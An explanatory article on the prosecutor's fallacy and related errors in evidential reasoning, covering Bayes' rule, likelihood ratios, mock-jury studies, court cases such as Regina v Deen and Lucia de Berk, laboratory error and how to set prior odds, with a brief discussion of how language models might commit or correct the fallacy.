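# Language models and the prosecutor's fallacy in evidential reasoning

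## The probabilities a fact-finder needs and how they are confused

The prosecutor's fallacy is the error of treating the probability of the evidence, if the accused is innocent, as the probability that the accused is innocent. Suppose one person in a million has the DNA profile of a bloodstain found at a crime scene, and the accused has that profile. Anyone who concludes from this that the accused has only a one-in-a-million chance of being innocent has committed the fallacy. Statisticians call this error transposing the conditional. Thompson and Schumann (1987), in *Interpretation of Statistical Evidence in Criminal Trials*, named both the prosecutor's fallacy and its opposite, the defence attorney's fallacy. Kaye (2025), in *Reference Guide on Human DNA Identification Evidence*, a chapter of the science manual used by American federal judges, cites instances of the prosecutor's fallacy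 from defence lawyers, scientists, journalists and judges as well as prosecutors.

The error matters because the person deciding a case and the expert testifying in it work with different probabilities. The fact-finder (the judge, jury or tribunal that decides what happened) wants to know how probable a hypothesis is given the evidence. A forensic scientist can usually state only how probable the evidence is given a hypothesis. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, also have to get from the second probability to the first whenever someone asks them what a piece of evidence proves.

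### Conditional probability and Bayes' rule

A conditional probability is the probability of one thing on the assumption that another is true. Mathematicians write it P(A | B) and read it as "the probability of A given B". The order of A and B matters. *Statistics and probability for advocates* (Royal Statistical Society and Inns of Court College of Advocacy, 2017) illustrates this with a poker game usually credited to John Maynard Keynes. The Archbishop of Canterbury deals the first hand and gives himself a straight flush. Of the 2,598,960 possible hands, 36 are straight flushes, so the probability of this hand, given honest dealing, is about 1 in 72,000. Most people would still put the probability of honest dealing, given this hand, close to 1, because they already believed that an archbishop was very unlikely to cheat.

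The prior is the probability of a hypothesis before considering a given item of evidence, and the posterior is its probability afterwards. The likelihood ratio connects the two. It is how many times more probable the evidence is under one hypothesis than under its rival.

The connection is simplest in odds, which are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false. Odds of 2 to 1 on a hypothesis are a probability of two-thirds. In this form Bayes' rule is a single multiplication:

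posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Written out for a hypothesis H, its rival "not H" and evidence E:

P(H | E) / P(not H | E) = [P(H) / P(not H)] × [P(E | H) / P(E | not H)]

A likelihood ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged. A ratio above 1 favours H, and a ratio below 1 favours the rival. The ratio determines how far the odds should move, but the final odds also depend on the starting odds.

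Cuellar (2025), in *The Prosecutor's Fallacy and Expert Testimony*, accordingly assigns the likelihood ratio to the expert and the prior odds to the fact-finder, who multiplies the two, perhaps informally. A DNA analyst knows how rare a profile is but has no expertise on whether the suspect has an alibi, so the analyst cannot give the posterior. Aitken, Roberts and Jackson (2010), in *Fundamentals of Probability and Statistical Evidence in Criminal Proceedings*, a guide for British courts, likewise want experts generally to give only the probability of the evidence under each of two competing propositions.

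### A one-in-a-million match

Suppose the DNA profile of a stain has a random match probability of 1 in 1,000,000, which is the chance that an unrelated person picked at random would match it. The police test a suspect, who matches. Another 500,000 people could have left the stain (settling on such a figure is itself hard). The example assumes that the laboratory made no mistake, that the true source is certain to match, that none of the others is a close relative of the source, and that nothing else in the case makes any one of these 500,001 people more likely than another to be the source.

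The prior odds that the suspect is the source are then 1 to 500,000. If the suspect is the source, the probability of a match is 1. If not, it is 1/1,000,000. The likelihood ratio is the first divided by the second, or 1,000,000. So:

posterior odds = (1 / 500,000) × 1,000,000 = 2

The odds are 2 to 1 that the suspect left the stain, so the chance that somebody else left it is 1 in 3, far higher than 1 in a million.

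Counting people gives the same answer without the formula. Among 500,000 innocent candidates, each with one chance in a million of matching, the expected number of matches is half a person. Add the true source, who matches for certain, and there are 1.5 expected matches, of which the source makes up two-thirds. Half a person is awkward to picture, so imagine 1,000 cases exactly like this one and add up everybody in them:

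| | Match | No match | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| True sources | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Other people | 500 | 499,999,500 | 500,000,000 |
| Total | 1,500 | 499,999,500 | 500,001,000 |

Both probabilities count the same 500 people, who match by coincidence. They are 1 in a million of the 500 million people who are not a source, and 1 in 3 of the 1,500 people who match. The prosecutor's fallacy divides by the first group when it should divide by the second. The Royal Statistical Society and Inns of Court College of Advocacy give a similar table for a population of 10,000, in which one person is guilty and 1 person in 1,000 has a particular blood trait. In that table, the innocent people who match make up about 0.09% of all innocent people and 90% of all people who match.

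Aitken and colleagues stress that an expected number is a projection, just as five is the expected number of heads in ten tosses of a fair coin. Any single case may contain no innocent match, one, or several. The chance of at least one among the 500,000 others is about 39%. This probability differs from both the 1 in a million and the 1 in 3, and people also confuse it with the random match probability.

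The 2 to 1 odds depend heavily on the assumption about the laboratory. A random match probability covers only one cause of a false match, a coincidence between two profiles that the laboratory has read correctly. Kaye lists others, including contamination, a mislabelled sample and fraud. Any appreciable chance of these makes a match more probable for someone who is not the source, which lowers the likelihood ratio and therefore the odds.

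### Four errors

Someone who commits the prosecutor's fallacy here says there is a one in a million chance that anyone but the suspect left the stain. The true chance is more than 300,000 times larger. The statement would be about right only if the prior odds had been even, because the posterior odds would then be a million to one and the chance of another source would be 1 in 1,000,001. Cuellar therefore describes the fallacy, in cases where an expert reports a likelihood ratio, as assuming that the prior odds equal 1. The fallacy does not always hurt the accused. If other evidence had already made the odds 10 to 1 that the suspect was the source, the correct chance of another source after the match would be about 1 in 10 million, and "one in a million" would understate the case against the suspect.

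Base-rate neglect can produce the same number as the prosecutor's fallacy through a different mistake. A base rate is how common a trait or event is in the relevant population before anyone considers evidence specific to the case, and neglecting it means giving it too little weight or none. The base rate that matters here is that of being the source, 1 in 500,001. (The rarity of the DNA profile is also a frequency in a population, but it enters the calculation through the likelihood ratio.) A person may understand that "one in a million" describes how often people who are not the source would match, and still forget that the suspect began as one of about half a million candidates. If they ignore the base rate entirely and start from even odds, they get posterior odds of a million to one. If they give it some weight but too little, the result lies between the correct odds and a million to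 one. For example, starting from odds of 1 to 1,000 gives posterior odds of 1,000 to 1.

Cuellar's formulation gets the arithmetic right, but it treats transposing the conditional and neglecting the base rate as one error, and they need different remedies. Someone who transposes the conditional misunderstands what the number is a probability of, and clearer wording may correct that. Someone who neglects the base rate understands the number but needs to be reminded of the prior. Either error can produce a final answer of "about one in a million", so a test that distinguishes them has to vary the prior or include a question about what that figure refers to.

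The defence attorney's fallacy is to treat a match as nearly worthless because many other people would match too. In the example, counsel would observe that there is one chance in three that somebody else left the stain and conclude that the DNA proves nothing. The one in three is correct, but the conclusion does not follow, because before the match the chance that somebody else was the source was 500,000 in 500,001. The match multiplied the odds that the suspect was the source by a million. A witness description might also fit the suspect. If it is independent of the DNA and 50 times more probable if the suspect is the source than if not, it raises the odds from 2 to 1 up to 100 to 1. Without the match, the same description would leave the odds at 1 to 10,000. The Royal Statistical Society and Inns of Court College of Advocacy locate the fault in using a true statement about the number of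 matching people to override the other evidence in the case.

In practice, the argument also often assumes too large a pool of possible suspects. Kaye imagines counsel arguing that three or four people in a metropolitan area of 3.6 million would share a one-in-a-million profile, and that the defendant is just one of them. This treats all 3.6 million as equally likely suspects, which is unrealistic once there is any other evidence against the defendant.

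The last error arises only when there is more than one item of evidence. Items are dependent when they share a source or a cause of error, so that the second adds less than it would alone. Double counting means combining such items as if they were independent. Suppose a second laboratory analyses the same stain and the same suspect, and also reports a match. Multiplying the two likelihood ratios of a million would make the posterior odds 2 million to 1. But a suspect who matched by coincidence the first time will match again in every repeat, so the second test does not make coincidence less likely. It only helps to rule out laboratory error, which the example assumed did not occur.

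### Being the source and being guilty

Whether the defendant left the stain is a separate question from whether he is guilty, and the US Supreme Court distinguished the two in *McDaniel v. Brown* (2010), a case about DNA testimony. The UNC School of Government's *DNA Test Results* quotes the ruling as saying that a juror commits the prosecutor's fallacy by taking a random match probability of 1 in 10,000 for the chance that someone else was the source. The Court said it is a further error to equate the probability that the defendant was the source with the probability that he is guilty, unless guilt is the only possible explanation for the trace. Someone who hears a random match probability of one in a million and concludes "There is one chance in a million that he is innocent" makes both errors.

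Aitken and colleagues sort the questions by level. The source level concerns whether the blood on a jacket came from the victim, and the activity level concerns whether the wearer struck the victim. The calculation at the activity level has to include an innocent account, such as that the wearer was a passer-by who was sprayed with blood while giving first aid. The offence level adds legal and moral judgments, such as whether a complainant consented, which experts should leave to the court. Because DNA profiling has become so sensitive, they also add a more cautious level below the source. This level concerns whether the DNA is the suspect's, even when nobody can tell whether it came from blood, saliva or skin.

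The probability that a suspect is guilty can be lower than the probability that the suspect left the stain. Suppose that only the person who left the stain could have committed the crime, and that the rest of the evidence gives a 90% chance that this person did. In the example, the probability that the suspect left the stain is two-thirds, so the probability of guilt is 90% of that, or 60%. This falls short of proof beyond reasonable doubt, even with a one-in-a-million match.

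### What a language model brings to the problem

A language model is a neural network, a very large set of adjustable numbers, that developers train to predict the next fragment of text across an enormous body of human writing. They then train it further to follow instructions and give useful answers. In reasoning mode, the model works through intermediate steps before it answers. On the DNA example, it can write down the prior odds, the likelihood ratio and their product. Otherwise it might have to produce a figure almost at once. Its training text contains both the errors and their corrections. Kaye quotes a legal treatise's claim that nearly every American appellate decision on whether a "cold hit" (a match from searching a DNA database) is sufficient evidence has committed the prosecutor's fallacy. He also cites a federal appeals court that wrote of a 1-in-7.663-quadrillion chance that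 the DNA "came from someone else". A model could pick up that phrasing. But its training text is also likely to include statistics textbooks and guides for lawyers that name the fallacy and work through the right answer, so a model could also have learned to correct a barrister who commits it. The same model might do both, solving the problem when it looks like a textbook exercise and transposing the conditional halfway through a long case summary that doesn't mention probability.

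## Stating what a single forensic finding shows

A small change of wording can turn an expert's correct report of a match into the prosecutor's fallacy. In the earlier bloodstain example, the random match probability is one in a million, 500,000 other people could have left the stain, and the match brings the odds that the suspect is the source to 2 to 1.

| | Sentence | In the example |
|---|---|---|
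| Correct | A match is a million times more probable if the suspect left the stain than if an unrelated person did. | True |
| Transposed | It is a million times more probable that the suspect left the stain than that somebody else did. | False: it is twice as probable |
| Ambiguous | The chance that this match is a coincidence is one in a million. | True on one reading, false on the other |

The ambiguous sentence can mean that if somebody else left the stain, the suspect had a one in a million chance of matching it, which is true. It can also mean that, given the match, there is a one in a million chance that it is a coincidence. This second reading is false, because a coincidental match means that somebody else left the stain, and the chance of that is 1 in 3. A listener can't tell which meaning the expert intended, and the expert may not have noticed the ambiguity.

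In the correct sentence, the number describes the match, and the question of who left the stain comes after the word "if". The word "unrelated" also matters, because relatives are more likely to match by chance. The Australian Law Reform Commission's *Presentation of DNA evidence* notes that a coincidental match is more probable when the real offender belongs to the suspect's family, and perhaps even when the two come from the same ethnic community. If the defence is that the suspect's brother did it, the ratio should be calculated for a brother instead of a stranger.

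### How often people accept the inversion

In their first experiment, Thompson and Schumann gave 144 students a written case about a robber in a ski mask. Police had caught a suspect near the shop and found the mask in a nearby bin. A hair inside it was indistinguishable from the suspect's. Half the students read that there was only a 2% chance of such a match if the suspect was innocent. The other half read that 2% of people have such hair, or about 20,000 people in a city of a million. Both groups received the same information about rarity, but 16 of the 72 students in the first group (22%) then put the probability of guilt at exactly 98%, compared with 3 of 72 (4%) in the second. Thompson and Schumann treated that answer, 100% minus 2%, as a sign of the prosecutor's fallacy. They treated an estimate that did not change after the hair evidence as a sign of the defence attorney's fallacy.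 Such estimates came from 8% of the first group and 17% of the second, a difference that could easily be chance.

Most students made neither error but gave the hair too little weight. Their estimates averaged 63% after they read about it, whereas applying Bayes' rule to their starting estimates would have given an average of 93%. A student who started at the average of 25% should have ended at about 94%. In this case, the students who transposed the conditional reasoned badly but came closer to the right answer than the average student did.

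The second experiment gave 73 students an argument for each fallacy. In the case they read, a detective thinks there is a 10% chance that a neighbour committed a murder, then learns that the neighbour shares the killer's blood type, which one person in 100 has. The correct new probability is 92%. One argument was that the neighbour was 99% certain to be guilty, and 29% of the students called its reasoning correct. The other was that the blood type had little relevance because 2,000 people in the city shared it, and 69% called that correct. More students accepted the prosecutor's fallacy than used it themselves, as only three ever gave 99% as their own estimate. In contrast, 48 said at least once that the detective should not revise the 10% at all.

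Kaye, Hans and colleagues (2007), in *Statistics in the Jury Box*, simulated a jury more realistically than studies that have students read a page of text. They recruited 480 people who had answered a jury summons in Delaware, showed them a 70-minute filmed robbery trial and had them deliberate in 60 juries of eight. The evidence was mitochondrial DNA from hairs in the robber's sweatshirt. Everyone in a maternal line shares this DNA, so it identifies people much less precisely than ordinary DNA profiling. The prosecution's expert testified that one white man in 5,072 would match, which left six in the area. The defence's expert also counted near matches and put the number at 57. The prosecution avoided the prosecutor's fallacy, as the researchers had instructed, while defence counsel openly argued the defence attorney's fallacy.

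Of these jurors, 48% agreed that the DNA showed "about a 1% chance" that someone other than the defendant had committed the crime, and 40% agreed that the DNA was worthless because other people could have left the hairs. Kaye and colleagues think that the 48% overstates how many transposed the conditional. A juror who found the other evidence evenly balanced, and who took 1% as the chance of an innocent match, would correctly put the chance that someone else did it at 1 in 101. Among jurors who accepted that the test excluded at least 99% of the population, 55% also agreed with the 1% statement, compared with 39% of those who did not accept the 99% and so probably had some other reason for agreeing. The difference of 16 percentage points is a rough estimate of how many transposed the conditional. It is shaky because the two experts' match probabilities were about 0.02% and 0.2%, and a juror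 who transposed either of them exactly would have found 1% too high.

Thompson and Newman (2015), in *Lay Understanding of Forensic Statistics*, tested how people interpret different wordings of a forensic finding. They recruited 541 American adults online for a sexual assault case in which an expert linked the defendant, Brian Kelly, to the scene by DNA or by a shoeprint. The expert gave the strength of the link as a random match probability (one in a hundred or one in a million), as a likelihood ratio (a hundred or a million), or in words alone ("moderate support" or "very strong support"). Participants judged whether statements interpreting the testimony were correct. Two of the statements transposed the conditional. The table gives the share of participants who accepted each of these two, worded as it was for the stronger DNA evidence.

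| What the expert gave | "A million times more likely" to be from Kelly than from a random person | "Only one chance in a million" that it came from anyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Random match probability | 57% | 75% |
| Likelihood ratio | 91% | 62% |
| Words alone | 18% | 16% |

People tended to accept whichever false statement resembled what the expert had said. The low figures for participants who heard only words are less encouraging than they look, because the expert had given them no number and they had good reason to reject any statement containing one.

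The 91% figure probably overstates the problem. In the bloodstain example, once the suspect has matched, each of the other 500,000 people has one chance in 1.5 million of being the source. The suspect has two chances in three, which makes him a million times more likely to be the source than any one of them. A participant who took "a random person" to mean one particular stranger could therefore have correctly accepted the first statement. The second statement is false on any reading, yet 75% of those who heard a random match probability and 62% of those who heard a likelihood ratio accepted it. Participants nonetheless rated their own understanding of the evidence at 6 out of 7 on average.

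Estimates of how common the prosecutor's fallacy is depend heavily on how researchers look for it. Earlier experiments reviewed by Kaye and colleagues found rates from 0.3% to 22%. The 0.3% comes from a study that counted only people who put the probability of guilt at exactly 99.9975%. Few people commit the fallacy when they have to give a number themselves, but a majority approve a sentence that commits it.

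It is also unclear how much the error changes verdicts. Among Thompson and Newman's participants, 32% of those who accepted a transposed statement but not the defence attorney's fallacy voted to convict, compared with 15% of those who accepted neither, 3% of those who accepted only the defence attorney's fallacy, and 5% of those who accepted both. But people who already thought Kelly guilty may have been more willing to accept a statement that made him sound guilty. In the Delaware study, jurors accepted the 1% statement at almost the same rate whether they first leaned towards guilty (46%) or not guilty (47%).

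Professionals make the mistake too. Thompson and Schumann describe an experienced deputy district attorney who insisted that the probability of guilt is 1 minus the frequency of the matching trait, so a blood type found in 10% of people would make a matching defendant 90% likely to be guilty. If all lawyers and 10% of the general population owned briefcases, the same reasoning would wrongly give any man with a briefcase a 90% chance of being a lawyer.

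### The inversion in court

The English Court of Appeal addressed the prosecutor's fallacy in December 1993, in *Regina v Deen*. As Times Higher Education's *Probable cause?* recounts, people at the trial had confused a one in three million chance of finding the DNA evidence if the defendant was innocent with a one in three million chance that the defendant was innocent given the DNA evidence. The court held that this was unfair to Deen. Lawyers then examined DNA evidence in other cases more closely and found the same fallacy, and further convictions that rested mainly on DNA were overturned on appeal.

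In July 1996, in *Regina v Doheny, Adams*, the same court explained the fallacy and set out how experts and judges should handle DNA evidence. Lord Justice Phillips said that the significance of a match "will depend critically upon what else is known about the suspect", and gave the example of a suspect with a convincing alibi. In Bayesian terms, he was telling juries that the prior matters. The court also called the match statistic "highly probative" when enough other evidence accompanies it.

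In the Australian case *R v Keir*, the expert stated the DNA finding correctly, and the lawyers then inverted it. A woman had disappeared, and years later bone fragments turned up buried under her house. The expert compared their DNA with that of her parents and testified that the profile was 660,000 times more likely if the bones came from a child of that couple than if they came from a child of two random Australians. According to the Australian Law Reform Commission, the prosecution restated this as a 660,000 to one chance that the bones were the missing woman's. The trial judge repeated this to the jury and added that there was therefore a 660,000 to one chance that the witnesses who said they had seen her alive after her disappearance were wrong. Neither the judge nor defence counsel noticed the error, but the New South Wales Court of Criminal Appeal did. It quashed the conviction and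 ordered a retrial, as KASAMA (2002) reported.

The inversion probably distorted the first claim less than the second. Bones buried under a missing woman's house are quite likely to be hers even before anyone tests them, so the true odds may not have been far from 660,000 to one. But the reported sightings were evidence that she was alive, so they should have been included in the prior odds, which would have lowered the final odds. The prosecution instead treated 660,000 to one as the final odds and used it to dismiss the sightings.

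A case note on Keir at LEAP Legal Software again inverts the expert's sentence, giving the finding as a profile "660,000 times more likely to have come from" a child of the woman's parents. The expert had used the ratio to describe how probable the profile was, but this wording applies it to where the DNA came from. The same note lists the prosecutor's fallacy among the issues in the appeal. The site labels its notes, such as *R. v. Sing*, as AI-generated summaries. One error doesn't show how often AI systems do this, but it shows that an AI-generated summary can contain the fallacy even when it lists the fallacy as an issue.

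The prosecutor's fallacy can also arise without DNA evidence or a stated number. *Prosecutor's fallacy and conditional probability reasoning* (2022), a post on a New Zealand criminal law blog, discusses an appeal in which the only evidence of guilt was medical opinion on whether injuries came from an assault or an accident. The experts on both sides relied on studies of similar injuries whose causes were known. Such studies can help a doctor judge how often assaults and accidents produce an injury like this one, but the probability that this injury came from an assault also depends on everything else about the case.

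### One in 342 million

In March 2003 a court in The Hague sentenced the nurse Lucia de Berk to life imprisonment for killing or trying to kill patients at two hospitals. Suspicion had begun at a children's hospital, where she had worked 142 of the 1,029 shifts on her ward and all eight "incidents" (cases in which a patient needed resuscitation) had fallen in her shifts. The prosecutor asked a statistician, Henk Elffers, whether this could be chance. Meester, Collins and colleagues (2008), in *On the (ab)use of statistics in the legal case against the nurse*, explain how he arrived at his answer. (Two of them had testified for the defence.)

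Elffers assumed that incidents fall on shifts at random. Under that assumption, the probability that all eight would fall in de Berk's shifts is about 1 in 9 million. Because the investigation had started with the nurse whose record stood out, he multiplied this by 27, the number of nurses on the ward, which gave a little under 1 in 300,000. He then multiplied that by similar probabilities for two wards at another hospital where she had worked, and reached 1 in 342 million. He added that this did not by itself mean she was guilty.

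The figure is the probability of the evidence, assuming it arose by chance. The court concluded from it that de Berk was extremely unlikely to have experienced all the incidents "coincidentally", and that a connection between her presence and the incidents was therefore highly probable. This wording is ambiguous in the same way as the sentence in the bloodstain example, and Meester and colleagues leave open whether the 2003 judges inverted the probability. But they write that the court of appeal "certainly did" make the mistake while questioning two of them.

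The number was also wrong. Elffers multiplied the probabilities from three wards, a method that makes an ordinary record look rare if a nurse works on enough wards. If the chance of matching or exceeding her record is about one half on each ward, multiplying over 20 wards gives about one in a million. He had also used the children's hospital data twice, first to pick out a suspect and then to test the suspicion. When Meester and colleagues excluded that hospital and combined the other two wards properly, they got 0.022, or about 1 in 45. Straight Statistics' *Statistics in the dock* reports a recalculation of 1 in 48, and a further one of 1 in 9 by the statistician Richard Gill. *Elementary Statistics on Trial* (Gill, Groeneboom and de Jong, 2010) points out that the figure can rise so far partly because innocent nurses differ in how many incidents they meet, which Elffers's model did not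 allow for.

The appeal court upheld the conviction and removed the calculation from its reasons, but Gill and colleagues observe that the verdict still rested on the intuition that so many incidents were "very improbable". Without the number, that inference was harder to check. De Berk left prison in 2008 and was acquitted in 2010, when the head of the prosecution service apologised to her, as The Independent reported in *Apology for nurse jailed for murdering seven patients*.

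### When a small probability is strong evidence

A finding that is very improbable under innocence is still strong evidence when it is much more probable under guilt. In the bloodstain example, the tiny probability of a match under innocence produced a likelihood ratio of a million because a match was certain if the suspect was the source.

This second probability is easy to forget when the first is extremely small. *Healthcare serial killer or coincidence?* (Green, Gill and colleagues, 2022), a report for the Royal Statistical Society, mentions a Californian couple who won two lotteries in one day, at odds that someone put at 1 in 26 trillion. Nobody took this as proof of fraud. If someone had rigged both draws for a player we couldn't identify in advance, that player would still have been very unlikely to be this couple, so their win hardly favours fraud over luck. The report also describes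 the 1988 trial of Jane Bolding, an American nurse, at which an epidemiologist testified that the chance of so many cardiac arrests happening on her shifts by coincidence was "about one in 100 trillion". The judge acquitted her because the figures placed her at the scene but did not connect her with any criminal act.

Meester and colleagues calculated what the likelihood ratio might have been in de Berk's case, using data from the two wards at the second hospital. They compared the hypothesis that incidents were more frequent on her shifts, at the rate actually observed, with the hypothesis that incidents were as frequent on her shifts as on everyone else's. The ratio was about 91 if they estimated the normal rate from the other nurses' shifts, and about 25 if they estimated it from all shifts, including hers. So the shift data did count against her, but nowhere near enough to convict, because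 serial killers are very rare among nurses. Aart de Vos, an econometrician who joined the public debate about the case, started from a probability of guilt of 1 in 100,000. With a ratio of 91, that gives odds of guilt of only about 1 to 1,100.

Even that overstates the prosecution's case, because a higher rate of incidents can have an innocent cause. Dotto, Gill and Mortera (2022) describe one in *Statistical Analyses in the case of an Italian nurse*. Most deaths on the wards where the nurse Daniela Poggiali worked occurred in the morning, and full-time nurses like her worked mostly mornings. A court acquitted her in 2021.

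### Laboratory error puts a ceiling on the ratio

DNA seems to escape these difficulties, since the probability of a match if the suspect is the source is close to 1 and the probability of a coincidental match is minute. But a laboratory can also report a match in error, and Thompson and Newman build this into the likelihood ratio. Let m be the random match probability and e the false-positive rate, the chance that the laboratory reports a match when the profiles really differ. If the laboratory always reports a true match, then:

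likelihood ratio = 1 / [m + e × (1 − m)]

The bottom of the fraction adds up the two ways in which someone who is not the source can end up with a reported match. Either the profiles coincide, or they differ and the laboratory gets it wrong. With a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000, the formula gives:

| Random match probability | Ratio without laboratory error | Ratio with laboratory error |
|---|---|---|
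| 1 in 100 | 100 | 91 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 | 909 |
| 1 in a million | 1,000,000 | 999 |
| 1 in a billion | 1,000,000,000 | 1,000 |

The ratio cannot exceed 1,000, however rare the profile. This lowers the odds that the suspect is the source of the bloodstain from 2:1 to about 1:500. If a second laboratory repeated the test, and its errors were independent of the first's, the chance of two false positives would be one in a million. That is about the same as the chance of a coincidental match, so two reported matches would justify a ratio of about 500,000.

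Thompson and Newman's full formula has a further term for the chance that someone planted the evidence, which lowers the ceiling again. The right rates are hard to find. A laboratory's overall false-positive rate may be too high for a clean sample that two analysts have checked, and too low for a faint trace from a crowded scene. The Australian Law Reform Commission records a suggestion that match probabilities far below the error rate are irrelevant or unfairly prejudicial, and a proposal from several commentators to build the possibility of error into the statistic. The arithmetic supports the proposal, at least where anyone has a defensible estimate of the error rate, because a match probability of one in a billion sounds a thousand times stronger than one in a million but adds practically nothing at this laboratory's error rate.

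Jurors are unlikely to adjust for laboratory error unprompted. Kaye and colleagues cite a 1995 experiment by Koehler and others in which mock jurors who heard only a match probability of one in a billion convicted twice as often as those who also heard about laboratory error. In Thompson and Newman's study, the expert conceded under cross-examination that the figures covered only the chance of a coincidental match. Participants who had heard the stronger evidence still put the risk of a laboratory error lower than those who had heard the weaker evidence, although the rarity of a profile does not affect the chance that a technician mixes up two tubes.

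### Ratios, posteriors or words

The traditional remedy for the prosecutor's fallacy is for the expert to state the probability people want, that of the hypothesis given the evidence. Cuellar argues that this advice is outdated because it requires the expert to supply a prior, which she thinks the fact-finder should choose. She recommends that experts instead report the likelihood ratio and explain how to combine it with the fact-finder's own prior odds.

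Her example, adapted from a real case, concerns a murdered man whose jacket was missing the pull tab from one zipper. A year later, the police found a tab of the same kind in the defendant's garden. A shop employee said he had ordered five million such zippers for the state, and Cuellar supposes there were also 500 million zippers of other kinds. About 1% of all tabs would then match by chance, so the likelihood ratio is 101. A prosecutor who reads this as odds of 101 to 1 that the tab came from the victim's jacket commits the fallacy. Cuellar's prior is 1 in 505 million, one jacket among all the zippers in the state, which gives posterior odds of about 1 in 5 million.

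Her guess of 500 million does not affect the posterior odds, because more zippers of other kinds would raise the likelihood ratio and lower the prior by the same factor. The prior is the weak point because it rests on the assumption that the tab in the garden was equally likely to have come from any zipper in the state, as if the police had no other reason to connect the defendant with the dead man. An oversized pool of suspects like this often accompanies the defence attorney's fallacy. The example supports her case for leaving the prior to the fact-finder better than it supports her figure of 1 in 5 million.

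A more serious objection, which Cuellar acknowledges, is that people also misread likelihood ratios. In Thompson and Newman's study, 86% of people accepted at least one transposed statement after being given a likelihood ratio, the highest share for any format, compared with 78% for random match probabilities. Likelihood ratios also conveyed the strength of evidence poorly. When the evidence was a shoeprint, participants were more inclined to convict on strong evidence than on moderate evidence if the expert used a random match probability, but not if the expert used words or a likelihood ratio, even when the ratio was a million rather than a hundred. This problem did not arise with DNA evidence in any format. Thompson and Newman suspect that people already trust DNA and need more persuading about shoeprints.

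Many people also gave the numbers far too little weight. On average, participants who marked the chance of guilt on a scale that rose in powers of ten treated evidence worth a million as if it were worth about 100, and evidence worth 100 as if it were worth about 10. For DNA, at least, this was not unreasonable, because it roughly agreed with their own estimates of coincidence, laboratory error and planted evidence. For shoeprints, they changed their judgments of guilt less than their own estimates warranted.

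Verbal scales replace the numbers with words, which are less precise. A European guideline that Cuellar describes translates a likelihood ratio of 50 into "moderate" support, 500 into "moderately strong" and 5,000 into "strong". A British scale that Thompson and Newman quote uses "very strong" for everything from 10,000 to a million. A juror who hears "very strong" cannot tell whether the evidence would overcome prior odds of 1 to 500,000, because a ratio of a million would and a ratio of 10,000 would not. Of the three formats, the random match probability has the best record with jurors, but it leaves out the probability of the finding if the prosecution is right. This omission makes no practical difference for a clean DNA match, where that probability is close to 1, but for a cluster of deaths on a ward the court needs both that probability and the probability of the finding if the prosecution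 is wrong.

Steven Lund and Hari Iyer, whose work Cuellar discusses, object to this division of labour. They argue that Bayesian reasoning does not require jurors to adopt someone else's likelihood ratio, and that the expert should instead supply the information jurors need to form their own, however informally. Cuellar recommends using the expert's ratio directly and leaves their proposal to further research, but the arithmetic of laboratory error supports their view. If an expert reports a ratio of a million based on the profile alone, a juror who thinks the laboratory makes a false match once in a thousand tests should use a ratio of about a thousand.

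## Setting the prior probability

Cuellar leaves the prior odds to the fact-finder. Bozza, Taroni and Aitken (*In Defence of Subjectivity*, 2026) agree, because only the court sees the whole case. The court then needs a way to arrive at a number.

### A pool of possible suspects

One way to set the prior is to count the possible suspects and treat them all as equally likely, as in the bloodstain example. Aitken and Taroni (2008), in *Fundamentals of statistical evidence*, call these people the relevant population.

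The size of the pool can change the result completely. Suppose a match has a likelihood ratio of 10,000, and only the number of other people who could have left the trace varies:

| Other people in the pool | Prior odds | Posterior odds | Probability that the suspect is the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 to 100 | 100 to 1 | 99% |
| 10,000 | 1 to 10,000 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 1,000,000 | 1 to 1,000,000 | 1 to 100 | 1% |

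Someone who commits the prosecutor's fallacy would answer 99.99% in every row. A rough count is good enough when the pool is small, because going from 100 other people to 200 lowers the probability only from 99% to 98%. But going from 10,000 to 20,000 lowers it from 50% to 33%.

The pool of possible culprits can depend on the defence's account. Aitken and Taroni describe the murder of an English tourist in Hamilton, New Zealand, in 1992. A witness saw a man of Maori appearance run from the scene and later identified a Maori suspect as that man. If the defence says the witness picked the wrong man, the killer was probably still Maori. If it says the suspect ran away but killed nobody, the killer could be any New Zealander. Aitken and Taroni use the example to decide which population's DNA frequencies apply, but the same reasoning determines whom to include in the pool.

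In *The opportunity prior*, Fenton, Lagnado and colleagues (2017) call disagreement over priors one of the greatest obstacles to probabilistic reasoning in law, and note that even committed Bayesians often prefer to discuss only the likelihood ratio. They propose a rule for deciding who belongs in the pool of possible suspects. The rule extends the crime scene in space and time just far enough to include the closest point at which the suspect is known to have been. For example, if a camera filmed the suspect 400 metres from a stabbing ten minutes beforehand, the pool would be roughly everyone within 400 metres during those ten minutes. The rule applies only where a crime certainly took place and one person committed it.

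Other evidence can also set the prior, because the posterior after one item becomes the prior for the next. With 10,000 others in the pool, a witness description that multiplies the odds by 50, like the one in the bloodstain example, would bring them to 1 to 200 before the match and 50 to 1 after it. Each fact should be counted only once. Bozza and colleagues suggest that a judge might reasonably start at 1 in 100 for a suspect whom police found near a burglary, 500 metres away, shortly after it happened and who had no alibi. A judge who started from that prior and later treated the suspect's presence nearby as further evidence would count it twice.

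The prior is much lower when police find a suspect only by searching a DNA database. John Puckett became a suspect through a search of 338,000 profiles, and there was little other evidence against him. His profile had a frequency of 1 in 1.1 million. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* (2021), the defence's DNA expert multiplied this by the size of the database, as an American scientific committee had recommended in 1996, and got about 1 in 3. That is roughly the number of matches to expect among that many innocent people, but the trial had to settle whether Puckett was the source, and the search had also ruled out everyone else in the database. If there were a million other possible sources, including everyone else in the database, the match alone would give odds of 1.1 to 1 that Puckett was the source. Excluding the other people in the database leaves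 about 662,000 and raises the odds to about 1.7 to 1. A match found by searching a database is therefore slightly stronger evidence than an ordinary match. In a case like Puckett's, the low prior can leave real doubt even after strong evidence, but multiplying the match probability by the size of the database is the wrong way to allow for that.

### Trying a range of priors

A court can sometimes avoid choosing a specific prior. In *State v. Boyd*, a Minnesota paternity case, the expert's figures implied that a random man had a 1 in 1,121 chance of matching. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calculates that a prior of 1% would make the probability of paternity about 92%, and that any prior above about 0.8% puts it above 90%. Since the mother's testimony alone would justify a higher prior, people who disagree about the exact prior can still agree that the probability of paternity is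 above 90%.

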